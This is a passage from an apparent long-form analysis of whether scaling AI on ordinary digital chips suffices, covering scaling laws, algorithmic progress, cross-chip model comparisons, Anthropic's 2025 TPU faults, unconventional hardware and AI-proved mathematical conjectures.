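These values were slightly wrong because the program that fitted them stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. With their values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The correction matters more for advice about training, because the original fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the Chinchilla team's other two methods. The corrected fit implies that it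 should train on about 20, as Chinchilla did.

The corrected formula also predicts rapidly diminishing returns. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its tokens would need a hundred times the computation, and its loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.89. This would remove more than half of the remaining loss that scaling can remove, but lower perplexity only from 7.2 to 6.6. The formula is an empirical fit, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one that mostly predicts the loss of larger runs better.

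### Why the formula has no term for the chip

The formula has no term for hardware, and the experiment couldn't have produced one, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model on two generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. They assumed that the type of hardware doesn't matter and didn't test it.

The assumption is reasonable for ordinary digital chips. They all do the same arithmetic, apart from rounding, so the choice of chip should affect training time and power use but hardly affect what the model learns. This reasoning doesn't cover a machine that learns in some other way. If *E* is the unpredictability of text itself, no hardware could get below it, but a different kind of learner might have much smaller size and data terms. The scaling experiments can't rule that out because they were run only on digital chips, where the loss kept falling over the whole range tested.

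### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers now use much of their computation for reinforcement learning, which follows the training on text. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the results of reinforcement learning depend on computation. In most runs, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 problems and regularly measured how often the model solved them, with 16 attempts at each.

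The success rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*_max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᵏ)

Here *C* is the computation used so far, *R*₀ is the starting success rate and *R*_max is the ceiling. *M* is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. If *k* is 1, ten times *M* gives 91 percent of the possible gain, and a hundred times *M* gives 99 percent. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

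The ceiling depended on the method. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers, for example, raised it from 52 to 61 percent. If the curve is right, no amount of extra computation would have got the old method to 61 percent. This counts against the strictest version of the sufficiency claim, in which developers change only the amount of data, the model size and the computation. But the fix was a change to the program, and it ran on the same GPUs. A larger model also had a higher ceiling.

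*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that more computation also helps when a model is in use. An early example was OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. On a difficult American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, and 83 percent when it made 64 attempts at each and gave the most common answer. Using 64 times the computation raised the score by nine percentage points, another case of steady but diminishing returns.

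### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued from the history of the field that general methods able to use more computation had repeatedly beaten programs with human knowledge built into them. Many chess researchers had tried to encode how people understand the game, but the machine that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through enormous numbers of moves. Go followed the same pattern two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton reasoned that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually win. He named two such methods, search and learning.

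Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about which algorithms to look for. People often cite it in support of scaling, but it doesn't claim that scale makes algorithms unimportant. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues also showed that the choice of method matters, since some methods that looked best with a little computation fell behind with a lot. Sutton doubts that language models are the best example of his lesson, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

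### How much better algorithms contributed

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same result. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of 231 models, found that the computation needed halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which pools this estimate with three others, gives the study's 95 percent range as 4.5 to 14.3 months. By this measure, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over the period, while the computation used for training grew about ten-million-fold. The 2024 study therefore concluded that algorithms had mattered less than added computation.

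Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gain. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer itself, reduced computation by a factor of about 8 at this scale, far less than the factor of 22,000.

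Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is because some inventions save proportionally more computation as models grow. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computation that notable models typically used by 2023, which was well below that of the largest models, and could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. A factor of 352 came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, and a further factor of 3.7 came from Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data.

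So an LSTM trained with the typical computing budget of a notable 2023 model would have done about as well as an early Transformer trained with 1/352 of the computation. Those budgets were growing about fourfold a year, which would put the LSTM roughly four years behind. But the largest networks in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates across at least five orders of magnitude in computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling. If their computing budgets had been fixed, they might have looked for algorithms that made better use of small budgets.

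*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a harder version of the MMLU exam. Training computation explained only 32 percent of the differences in performance among all the models, but 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best ones. Improvements shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation, while the computation used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

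The figure of 5,000 is probably misleading. The comparison runs from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, computation for the most computation-intensive models grows fivefold a year, and at that rate budgets would have grown about thirteenfold between the two models. Llama 2 was a small starting point, since OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which by outside estimates used far more computation. If the comparison had started with a larger model, more of the improvement would have been attributed to algorithms.

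Estimates of how fast algorithms are improving vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers from the falling price of using models that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a far higher figure by measuring how fast the computation needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a small model can be trained on a large one's answers. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97 percent of the performance of the larger model it was trained to imitate, with 3 percent of the training computation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times, but he calls the evidence shoddy. The underlying studies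 mostly assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and none fully captures improvements in reinforcement learning.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the yearly growth into three factors. Chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. These multiply to about 11. Researchers usually divide the credit by logarithms, so a factor of 9 counts twice as much as a factor of 3. By this method, algorithms get 45 percent. Using Ho's best guess of 10 for algorithms instead of 3 raises their share to 64 percent, and the ends of his range give 34 and 75 percent.

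### What the phrase "data and scale" leaves out

If algorithms account for between a third and three-quarters of the progress, "data and scale" is a poor description of what developers did. Ho suspects that most of the improvement credited to algorithms came from better data, such as carefully filtered text and examples that other models generated. But even then, people had to invent ways to choose and produce that data.

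The percentages also make the contributions of architecture and scale look more separate than they are, because each depended on the other. The Transformer's advantage was small at small scale, and scaling LSTMs would have brought much less improvement for the same money.

These results do not weaken the sufficiency claim where hardware is concerned, since the Transformer, the Chinchilla balance and the reasoning models all use ordinary digital chips. They give little support to the strict reading of the claim, that today's algorithms need only more data and computation, because the algorithms kept changing. They fit much better with a looser reading, that digital chips are enough if people keep improving what runs on them.

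### Lower error and greater ability

Critics of scaling laws rightly object that predicting text well isn't the same as being able to do things. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at guessing the next token than even fairly small language models, even though those models were far behind people at most useful tasks. The loss also doesn't show which abilities will improve. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97, a difference of just over 1 percent. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, and beat what forecasters had expected from the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. It did better than Gopher on 51 of the exam's 57 subjects and worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

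Training computation also predicts exam scores, though less precisely. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the computation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that answers 50 percent of questions correctly would therefore reach about 69 percent with ten times the computation and 83 percent with a hundred times. Khatri and colleagues directly measured how many problems their model solved, and the model also improved on a separate mathematics competition.

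Sutskever thinks test scores mislead people about what models can do. In *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel about a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He compares the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and says a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. If he is right, test scores overstate how far scaling has brought models towards doing whole jobs. More tests of the same kind could not easily answer this objection, which is one reason to look at real work as well.

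### Limits on text, chips and power

One or two more large increases in scale could exhaust the usable human text on the public internet. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that training a 10-trillion-parameter model with the best use of computation would take about 216 trillion.

Running out of text may be less of a limit than it seems. At the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3, the data term in the corrected formula has shrunk to about 0.02. Unlimited text of the same quality would lower the loss by only about 1 percent, assuming the formula still holds so far beyond the experiments behind it. Developers can also repeat good text, have models write new examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and a program checks them. Khatri and colleagues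 needed only about 53,000 problems, which the model practised on several times. Reinforcement learning works best where attempts are easy to check, so finite text may remain a limit for skills such as writing a good novel.

Chips, power and money are finite too. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes a study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, that looked for bottlenecks in computation, power and data up to 2030 and found that each could probably be overcome. Spending has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. That pace can't last long, because three more years of it would bring one company's spending to about $2.5 trillion a year.

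Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to improve more slowly when growth in computation slows, unless better algorithms make up the difference. This slowdown is the most serious objection to the sufficiency claim, because each further gain multiplies the cost. It would also support the efficiency claim if the money ran out before models surpassed people. But it doesn't show that models will fall short, since nobody knows how much further loss must fall, or how much more computation is needed, for a given model to match a given human ability.

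### Researchers who doubted that scaling would suffice

Many experts have thought that scaling would fall short. The best-known survey was published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), with a panel report on the future of the field. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that investment in scaling had gone ahead without a matching effort to understand the systems.

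The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60 percent of respondents wanted a large role for symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules. The panel criticized current models because they plan poorly over long periods, can't keep learning after training and lack a human-like memory for events. These are criticisms of the models' design, and a digital chip can run a program with a better memory.

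Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said repeatedly in 2025 that larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence. He wanted systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data and use that knowledge to plan. He left Meta late that year to start a company to build such systems, which also use ordinary neural networks.

Sutskever's doubts are about learning. He told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning they transfer much less of what they learn to new situations. Evolution might explain why people see and move so well, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years, but it can hardly explain why people learn mathematics and programming so easily. He concludes that people have a better learning method, and that researchers can probably find it. He mentioned one possible hardware obstacle,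 that human neurons may do more computation than scientists think. That would make a human-like learner more expensive to run, but he didn't suggest that it would need living cells. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, although "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Models have improved greatly since then, and in 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The doubters can still point to Epoch AI's finding in November 2026 that none of six leading models did Epoch's own work to the standard it expects of employees. They were also right that larger training runs would not be the only way to improve models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. The same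 page lists a study which found that reasoning models were as big an advance as the Transformer on at least some tests. New methods mattered, as most of the doubters had said, and developers ran them on the same kinds of chip as before.

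## Comparisons of similar models on different chips

Hoffmann and colleagues used only Google's chips, but companies have since trained large models on chips from several rival makers. If a chip's design limited what a network could learn, models trained on some chips should do clearly worse than similar models trained on others.

### Which models use which chips

OpenAI credited Nvidia GPUs when it announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on its own TPUs, according to the 2025 model card. Amazon used both Nvidia GPUs and its own Trainium chips for the Nova models it released in 2024.

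Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it runs its Claude models on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* describes a campus for Anthropic with just under a million Trainium2 chips, although that doesn't show which models Anthropic trained there.

US restrictions on exports of the best Nvidia chips have given Chinese companies a strong reason to try other hardware. Their main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that an Ascend chip has a "cube" unit that multiplies tables of numbers and a "vector" unit for simpler operations on lists. A TPU passes numbers through a large grid of multipliers, while a GPU spreads the work over thousands of smaller, more flexible units. All three are digital silicon chips that do much the same arithmetic,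 so comparing them tests only a narrow range of hardware.

### Pangu Ultra and its GPU-trained rivals

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) compares a model with 135 billion parameters, which Huawei's Pangu team trained on 8,192 Ascend chips, with several others. The table shows it alongside two models trained on Nvidia GPUs. Training computation is again estimated at six FLOP per token for each parameter used. The scores are those Huawei reported for the models before any reinforcement learning.

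| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training chips | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H800 | Huawei Ascend |
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion | 135 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 13.2 trillion |
| Training computation (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.4 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 52.8 | 64.4 | 63.1 |
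| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0 | 61.6 | 62.5 |

Pangu Ultra did better than Llama with less than a third of the computation. It did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 but used three times as much computation. The chips are unlikely to explain either result. Huawei credits Pangu Ultra's lead over Llama to its architecture and the quality of its training data. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which gets more out of a given amount of computation by using only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.

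After further training, Pangu Ultra also matched DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. It scored 80.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and R1 scored 79.8. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about a third of a problem. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Pangu Ultra scored 66.5 and R1 scored 65.9.

Some of Huawei's other figures are uneven enough to warrant caution. On RACE-High, a reading test taken from school English exams, Pangu Ultra scored 97, while the three models Huawei compared it with scored between 50 and 57. On DROP, another reading test, it scored 61 and they scored between 81 and 89. The chips did the same arithmetic for both tests, so the unevenness is more likely to come from the training data or the way Huawei ran the tests than from the chips. Huawei devoted a fifth of the last phase of pretraining to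 instructions and examples, including its own question banks, which may have prepared the model unusually well for some exams.

Differences between companies can easily hide a small effect of hardware. In Huawei's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent on the AIME and DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8, although both were trained on Nvidia GPUs. R1, unlike GPT-4o, had learned to reason at length before answering. Matching models by size doesn't remove the problem. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* reports Alibaba's figures for a test of fixing real software bugs, on which a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73.4 and a 31-billion-parameter Google model scored 52.0.

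These comparisons can therefore rule out a large disadvantage for Ascend-trained models, but not one of a few points.

### The Ascend-trained models of 2026

More companies trained large models on Chinese chips in 2026, but few published comparisons with models trained on other chips. In January, China Telecom released TeleChat3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) noted that the company gave no comparison with Nvidia hardware and that no direct comparisons with GPT-5 or Claude had appeared.

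In July Huawei released openPangu-2.0-Pro, which has 505 billion parameters and uses 18 billion for each token. Huawei says it did all the pretraining on Ascend 910B chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). Training on about 34 trillion tokens took around 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Comparing the two models would have been useful, but Huawei's technical report contains no results for other companies' models, as the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) pointed out. The news report also said openPangu trailed the top models on complex software engineering.

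Training has been harder to move to Chinese chips than running finished models. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training, though it also covered a smaller success. According to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had handled the later stages of training for a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). That same month, the delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat-2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures as more models are being trained* in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

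China Telecom's paper *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a model with 285 billion parameters that the company had pretrained on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips by November. The model ranked third for programming and joint third for agent tasks on the November lists of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. That put it in the top tier of Chinese models, according to *陸國產替代加速度 中國電信推華為昇騰晶片訓練模型* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Many of its competitors were probably trained on Nvidia hardware. In a 2025 speech covered by Developing Telecoms' *Huawei Cloud upgrades LLMs with Pangu Models 5.5*, Zhang Ping'an, who runs Huawei's cloud business, said that every leading model other than Huawei's had used American chips.

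Speed is easier to judge when running a finished model. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, released its M4 model in December 2026 and said it produced 1,589 tokens a second on each Ascend 950DT chip. That matched the speed of smaller models on Nvidia's GB300, although the Ascend chip has half the memory bandwidth and only 13 percent of the maximum 4-bit arithmetic speed (Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*). Fetching data from memory often limits speed, and M4 fetches less because it attends to only a tiny fraction of the earlier text. Because MiniMax compared different models as well as different chips, its figures show what good software design can achieve on a weaker chip, but they don't measure how the chips compare on the same job.

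### How a trained network moves between chips

A trained network consists of its parameters and a description of the arithmetic to do with them, such as "multiply these two tables of numbers, then replace every negative result with zero". Any chip that can do this arithmetic and has enough memory can run the network. Developers can copy the network from an Nvidia machine to a TPU and should get nearly the same answers.

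Moving the software is harder. Lin, Pao and colleagues explain in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) that processors from Intel and AMD accept the same basic instructions, so a program written for one also works on the other. AI chips have no shared set of instructions. Each maker supplies a compiler for its own chip and a library of small programs tuned for common operations. When the developers of the image model *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) moved their code from GPUs to Ascend, they had to rebuild one component because it depended on an attention library that didn't exist for Ascend. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, has a separate Ascend version that replaces large parts of the original and doesn't support everything the Nvidia version does.

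Rounding can also make the same model give different outputs on different chips. A common 16-bit format keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their totals differ slightly. This usually has no visible effect, but occasionally two tokens are almost equally likely and the difference changes which one the model picks. The rest of the answer may then be worded differently, though there is no reason to expect it to be worse on average.

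Training could in principle amplify such differences, because each adjustment builds on the previous ones. Engineers at China Telecom and Huawei checked for this before training TeleChat3. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which the same model behaved differently on different hardware platforms. The engineers gave both versions the same starting parameters, data and settings. The loss agreed before the first adjustment but not afterwards, so the chips were making the same predictions and something in the learning step differed. The engineers compared the intermediate numbers and found that the software was inconsistent in applying weight decay, a routine step that shrinks parameters slightly during training. Once they fixed it, the loss curves agreed.

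This is better evidence than any comparison of exam scores, because the model and the data were the same and only the platform differed. Liu and colleagues don't name the other platform in their account of the case, and Huawei employees co-wrote the report. Still, the apparent difference between the chips came from an error in a program.

### The faults in Claude in August 2025

Anthropic's postmortem shows how such errors can affect a model in daily use. In August 2025 users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found three overlapping faults. One, unrelated to hardware, sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. This fault affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16 percent in the worst hour.

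The other two occurred on Google's TPUs. On August 25 Anthropic changed a setting on its TPU servers, and the change sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got an answer with a Thai word in the middle.

The remaining fault came from differences in rounding. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token, discards the very unlikely ones, and picks one of the rest at random. The calculation used 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, so Google's compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as the most likely sometimes identified different ones.

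As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.3010, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.3008. If one step sets the cutoff at the 32-bit value and another step compares the 16-bit value with it, the token falls just below the cutoff and the program discards it.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for some combinations of model and workload the compiled version returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging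 tools were on. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company switched to an exact method and did more of the calculations in 32-bit precision, which was slightly slower.

The parameters were fine, and software changes fixed all three faults, so the episode gives no reason to think that TPUs can't run Claude as well as GPUs do. It does show that engineers have to work to make a model behave the same on two chips and constantly check that it does, and that a benchmark score from one platform may not hold on another.

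### Chips that work like neurons

Intel's Loihi 2 differs much more from a GPU. It is a digital chip that borrows two features of the brain. The chip keeps each artificial neuron's state in memory next to the circuits that update it, which saves the energy a GPU uses to move numbers to and from separate memory. Neurons also send signals only when there is new information to pass on, so inactive parts of the network use little power.

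A standard Transformer is a poor fit for this design because it multiplies huge tables of numbers at every step. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters that avoids such multiplication. Most of its weights are −1, 0 or +1, so the chip only has to add, subtract or skip each input. The model also replaces attention with a running summary of the text. In tests on a GPU, reducing the precision of the model's numbers to suit Loihi 2 did not lower its accuracy. In preliminary results, the model on Loihi 2 produced up to three times as many tokens per second as Transformers on a small Nvidia GPU for portable devices, using half the energy.

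That is a useful saving, but the team changed the network along with the chip, so some of it may come from the simpler arithmetic. The model was also thousands of times smaller than the largest language models, which need many chips that exchange signals quickly.

### Computing inside memory

An analog chip can multiply and add without digital arithmetic. It stores each weight as the conductance of a component, meaning how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. If two components have conductances of 2 and 3 and receive voltages of 4 and 1, their currents are 8 and 3, and the wire carries 11. This is the weighted sum an artificial neuron needs. Because the weights stay in place, the chip doesn't spend time or energy fetching them.

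The drawback is noise, since conductances drift and vary between components and the chip has to convert signals between analog and digital form. In 2025 Nathan Leroux and colleagues designed analog circuits for attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each token with earlier ones. These circuits store information about the earlier tokens as electric charge, which the chip can rewrite quickly as the text grows. The circuits distort the calculation too much to use a trained model's parameters as they are, so the team adapted the parameters of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and retrained them briefly. The adapted model handled text about as well as the original. The team estimated from simulations that attention would be up to 100 times faster than on a GPU and use up to 10,000 times less energy.

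These figures cover only attention. If attention takes 30 percent of a model's running time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole model runs only 1.4 times faster, because the other 70 percent takes as long as before. Lin and colleagues also describe this limit, known as Amdahl's law. Analog circuits could also do much of the remaining work if they are accurate enough. Julian Büchel and colleagues at IBM retrained a model with 3.8 billion parameters to tolerate simulated analog noise, and it performed about as well as a version with 4-bit weights on digital hardware.

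### Computing with light

Optical processors represent numbers by the brightness of light. A component that lets through 40 percent of a beam multiplies its brightness by 0.4, and a detector that collects several beams adds their brightness. Light can carry many signals at once and loses little energy, but the processor needs electronics to turn numbers into light and back.

Researchers at the company Lightmatter described an optical processor in *Nature* in April 2025. It ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as well as an image-recognition network and a program that plays Atari games. On many of these tasks, its accuracy was close to that of 32-bit digital hardware, a level earlier optical chips had not reached. It performed up to 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light.

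That works out at about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Nvidia's Rubin chip does about twice as many, 1.6 × 10¹², at its maximum speed and with its share of the data centre's power included. The comparison is rough because the two chips represent numbers differently. Optical hardware is at an early stage and may improve faster than digital chips, but this processor wasn't yet more energy-efficient.

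In all these experiments, the networks had learned most or all of what they knew on ordinary digital chips. The unusual hardware then carried out the same kind of calculation, or an approximation of it, with different efficiency. The results are therefore evidence about the efficiency claim. They give no sign that spikes, currents or light add an ability that digital chips lack, but the experiments weren't designed to look for one. A better test of that would train a network on such hardware from the start, with a method suited to it, at a scale comparable to today's models.

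### The hardware lottery

Tests of similar models on different chips are rare, partly because researchers tend to try the methods that suit the hardware they have. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then at Google, called this the "hardware lottery". An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it fits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost to other methods for decades, before there was hardware to test them properly. When backpropagation became standard in the 1980s, processors did one operation after another and were slow at the parallel arithmetic that large networks need. In 2012, Google researchers used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in frames from online videos. A year later, another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs, chips originally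 developed for video games.

Hooker also discusses capsule networks, which Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2017 as a better way to recognise objects from different angles. These networks need operations that GPUs and TPUs handle inefficiently, so even small experiments were slow. Nobody knows how well they would have performed with chips and software built for them.

China Telecom's engineers designed the largest model in *TeleChat to Xing4* partly to suit their hardware. The Ascend 910C is strong at multiplying large matrices and weaker at the small operations between layers, so they chose 45 layers with wider sub-networks over 60 layers with narrower ones, which made training about 10 percent faster. This choice probably did little harm, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that a network's shape hardly affects its loss. A method that needs a different kind of arithmetic is at much greater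 risk of being overlooked.

The hardware lottery weakens the argument that digital chips must be best because every leading model runs on them. The leading methods survived two decades of selection for speed on GPUs, so their success doesn't show that digital hardware is the best possible basis for intelligence. Chirimuuta's case that brains gain efficiency from their chemistry could be right even if nobody has yet built a machine that does the same. Researchers can simulate unusual methods on GPUs, but the simulations are often slow and therefore small. A method suited to analog or brain-inspired chips might, like the Transformer, show most of its advantage only at large scale, which small simulations would miss.

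## What models trained on digital chips have done against people

If a model running on digital chips beats the best people at a task, that task doesn't require qubits or living neurons, though other hardware may still be better for intelligence. The win doesn't show that digital chips are enough for any other task, so each kind of task needs its own comparison.

### Open problems in mathematics

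Unsolved mathematics problems are a good test of the common criticism that AI can only repackage what people have already written, because no training text contains the solutions and people can check the proofs.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Finer grids do a little better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for large enough *n* the count stays below *n*^1.01, or *n* to any other fixed power greater than 1. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this, so for some fixed power above 1, there are arbitrarily large values of *n* for which the count can exceed *n* to that power.

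Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes several outside mathematicians who saw the result early and published their reactions. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called it a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

A harder problem, about how waves focus, was solved in October. A wave that starts out spread around a sphere can run inwards and pile up near the centre, where it briefly becomes far higher than it was anywhere at the start. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that such extreme focusing can't last, and specified how much averaging over time should reduce it. In three dimensions, for example, mathematicians can measure a wave's size by cubing its height, adding up the cubes over all of space and taking the cube root, which gives extra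 weight to peaks. By this measure, a wave with a frequency of 1,000 can reach roughly ten times its starting size at the worst moment, because the factor grows with the cube root of the frequency. Sogge's "local smoothing" conjecture implies that if the sum also runs over a stretch of time, the factor grows more slowly than any positive power of the frequency.

People had settled the two-dimensional case in 2019. In three dimensions, they had proved the estimate for measures that raise the height to the power 10/3 or more, but not for the critical power, 3. OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and had the proof in Lean, a language for checking proofs, the next day, as Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports. Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (2023) explains that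 local smoothing implies a chain of other conjectures, ending with Kakeya's, which is about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. When Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved Kakeya's conjecture for three dimensions alone, another mathematician called it "a once-in-a-century kind of result" in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025).

In *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, Xiangyu Wang (2026) explains the method to other specialists. It attaches two artificial variables to each coordinate of space and time, then uses the wave to construct a table of quantities that are conserved in all these variables together. One entry, μ, measures the square of the wave's height after a kind of filtering. The next step is to solve a Monge-Ampère equation, which means finding a function whose second derivatives have a given determinant,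 in this case μ. In *n* dimensions, the solution's depth is of the order of μ to the power 1/(*n* − 1), and multiplying it by μ gives μ to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). Since μ is a height squared, the height appears to the power 2*n*/(*n* − 1). In three dimensions that power is 3, which is the critical power. The conservation law then bounds this quantity at later times by its value at the start.

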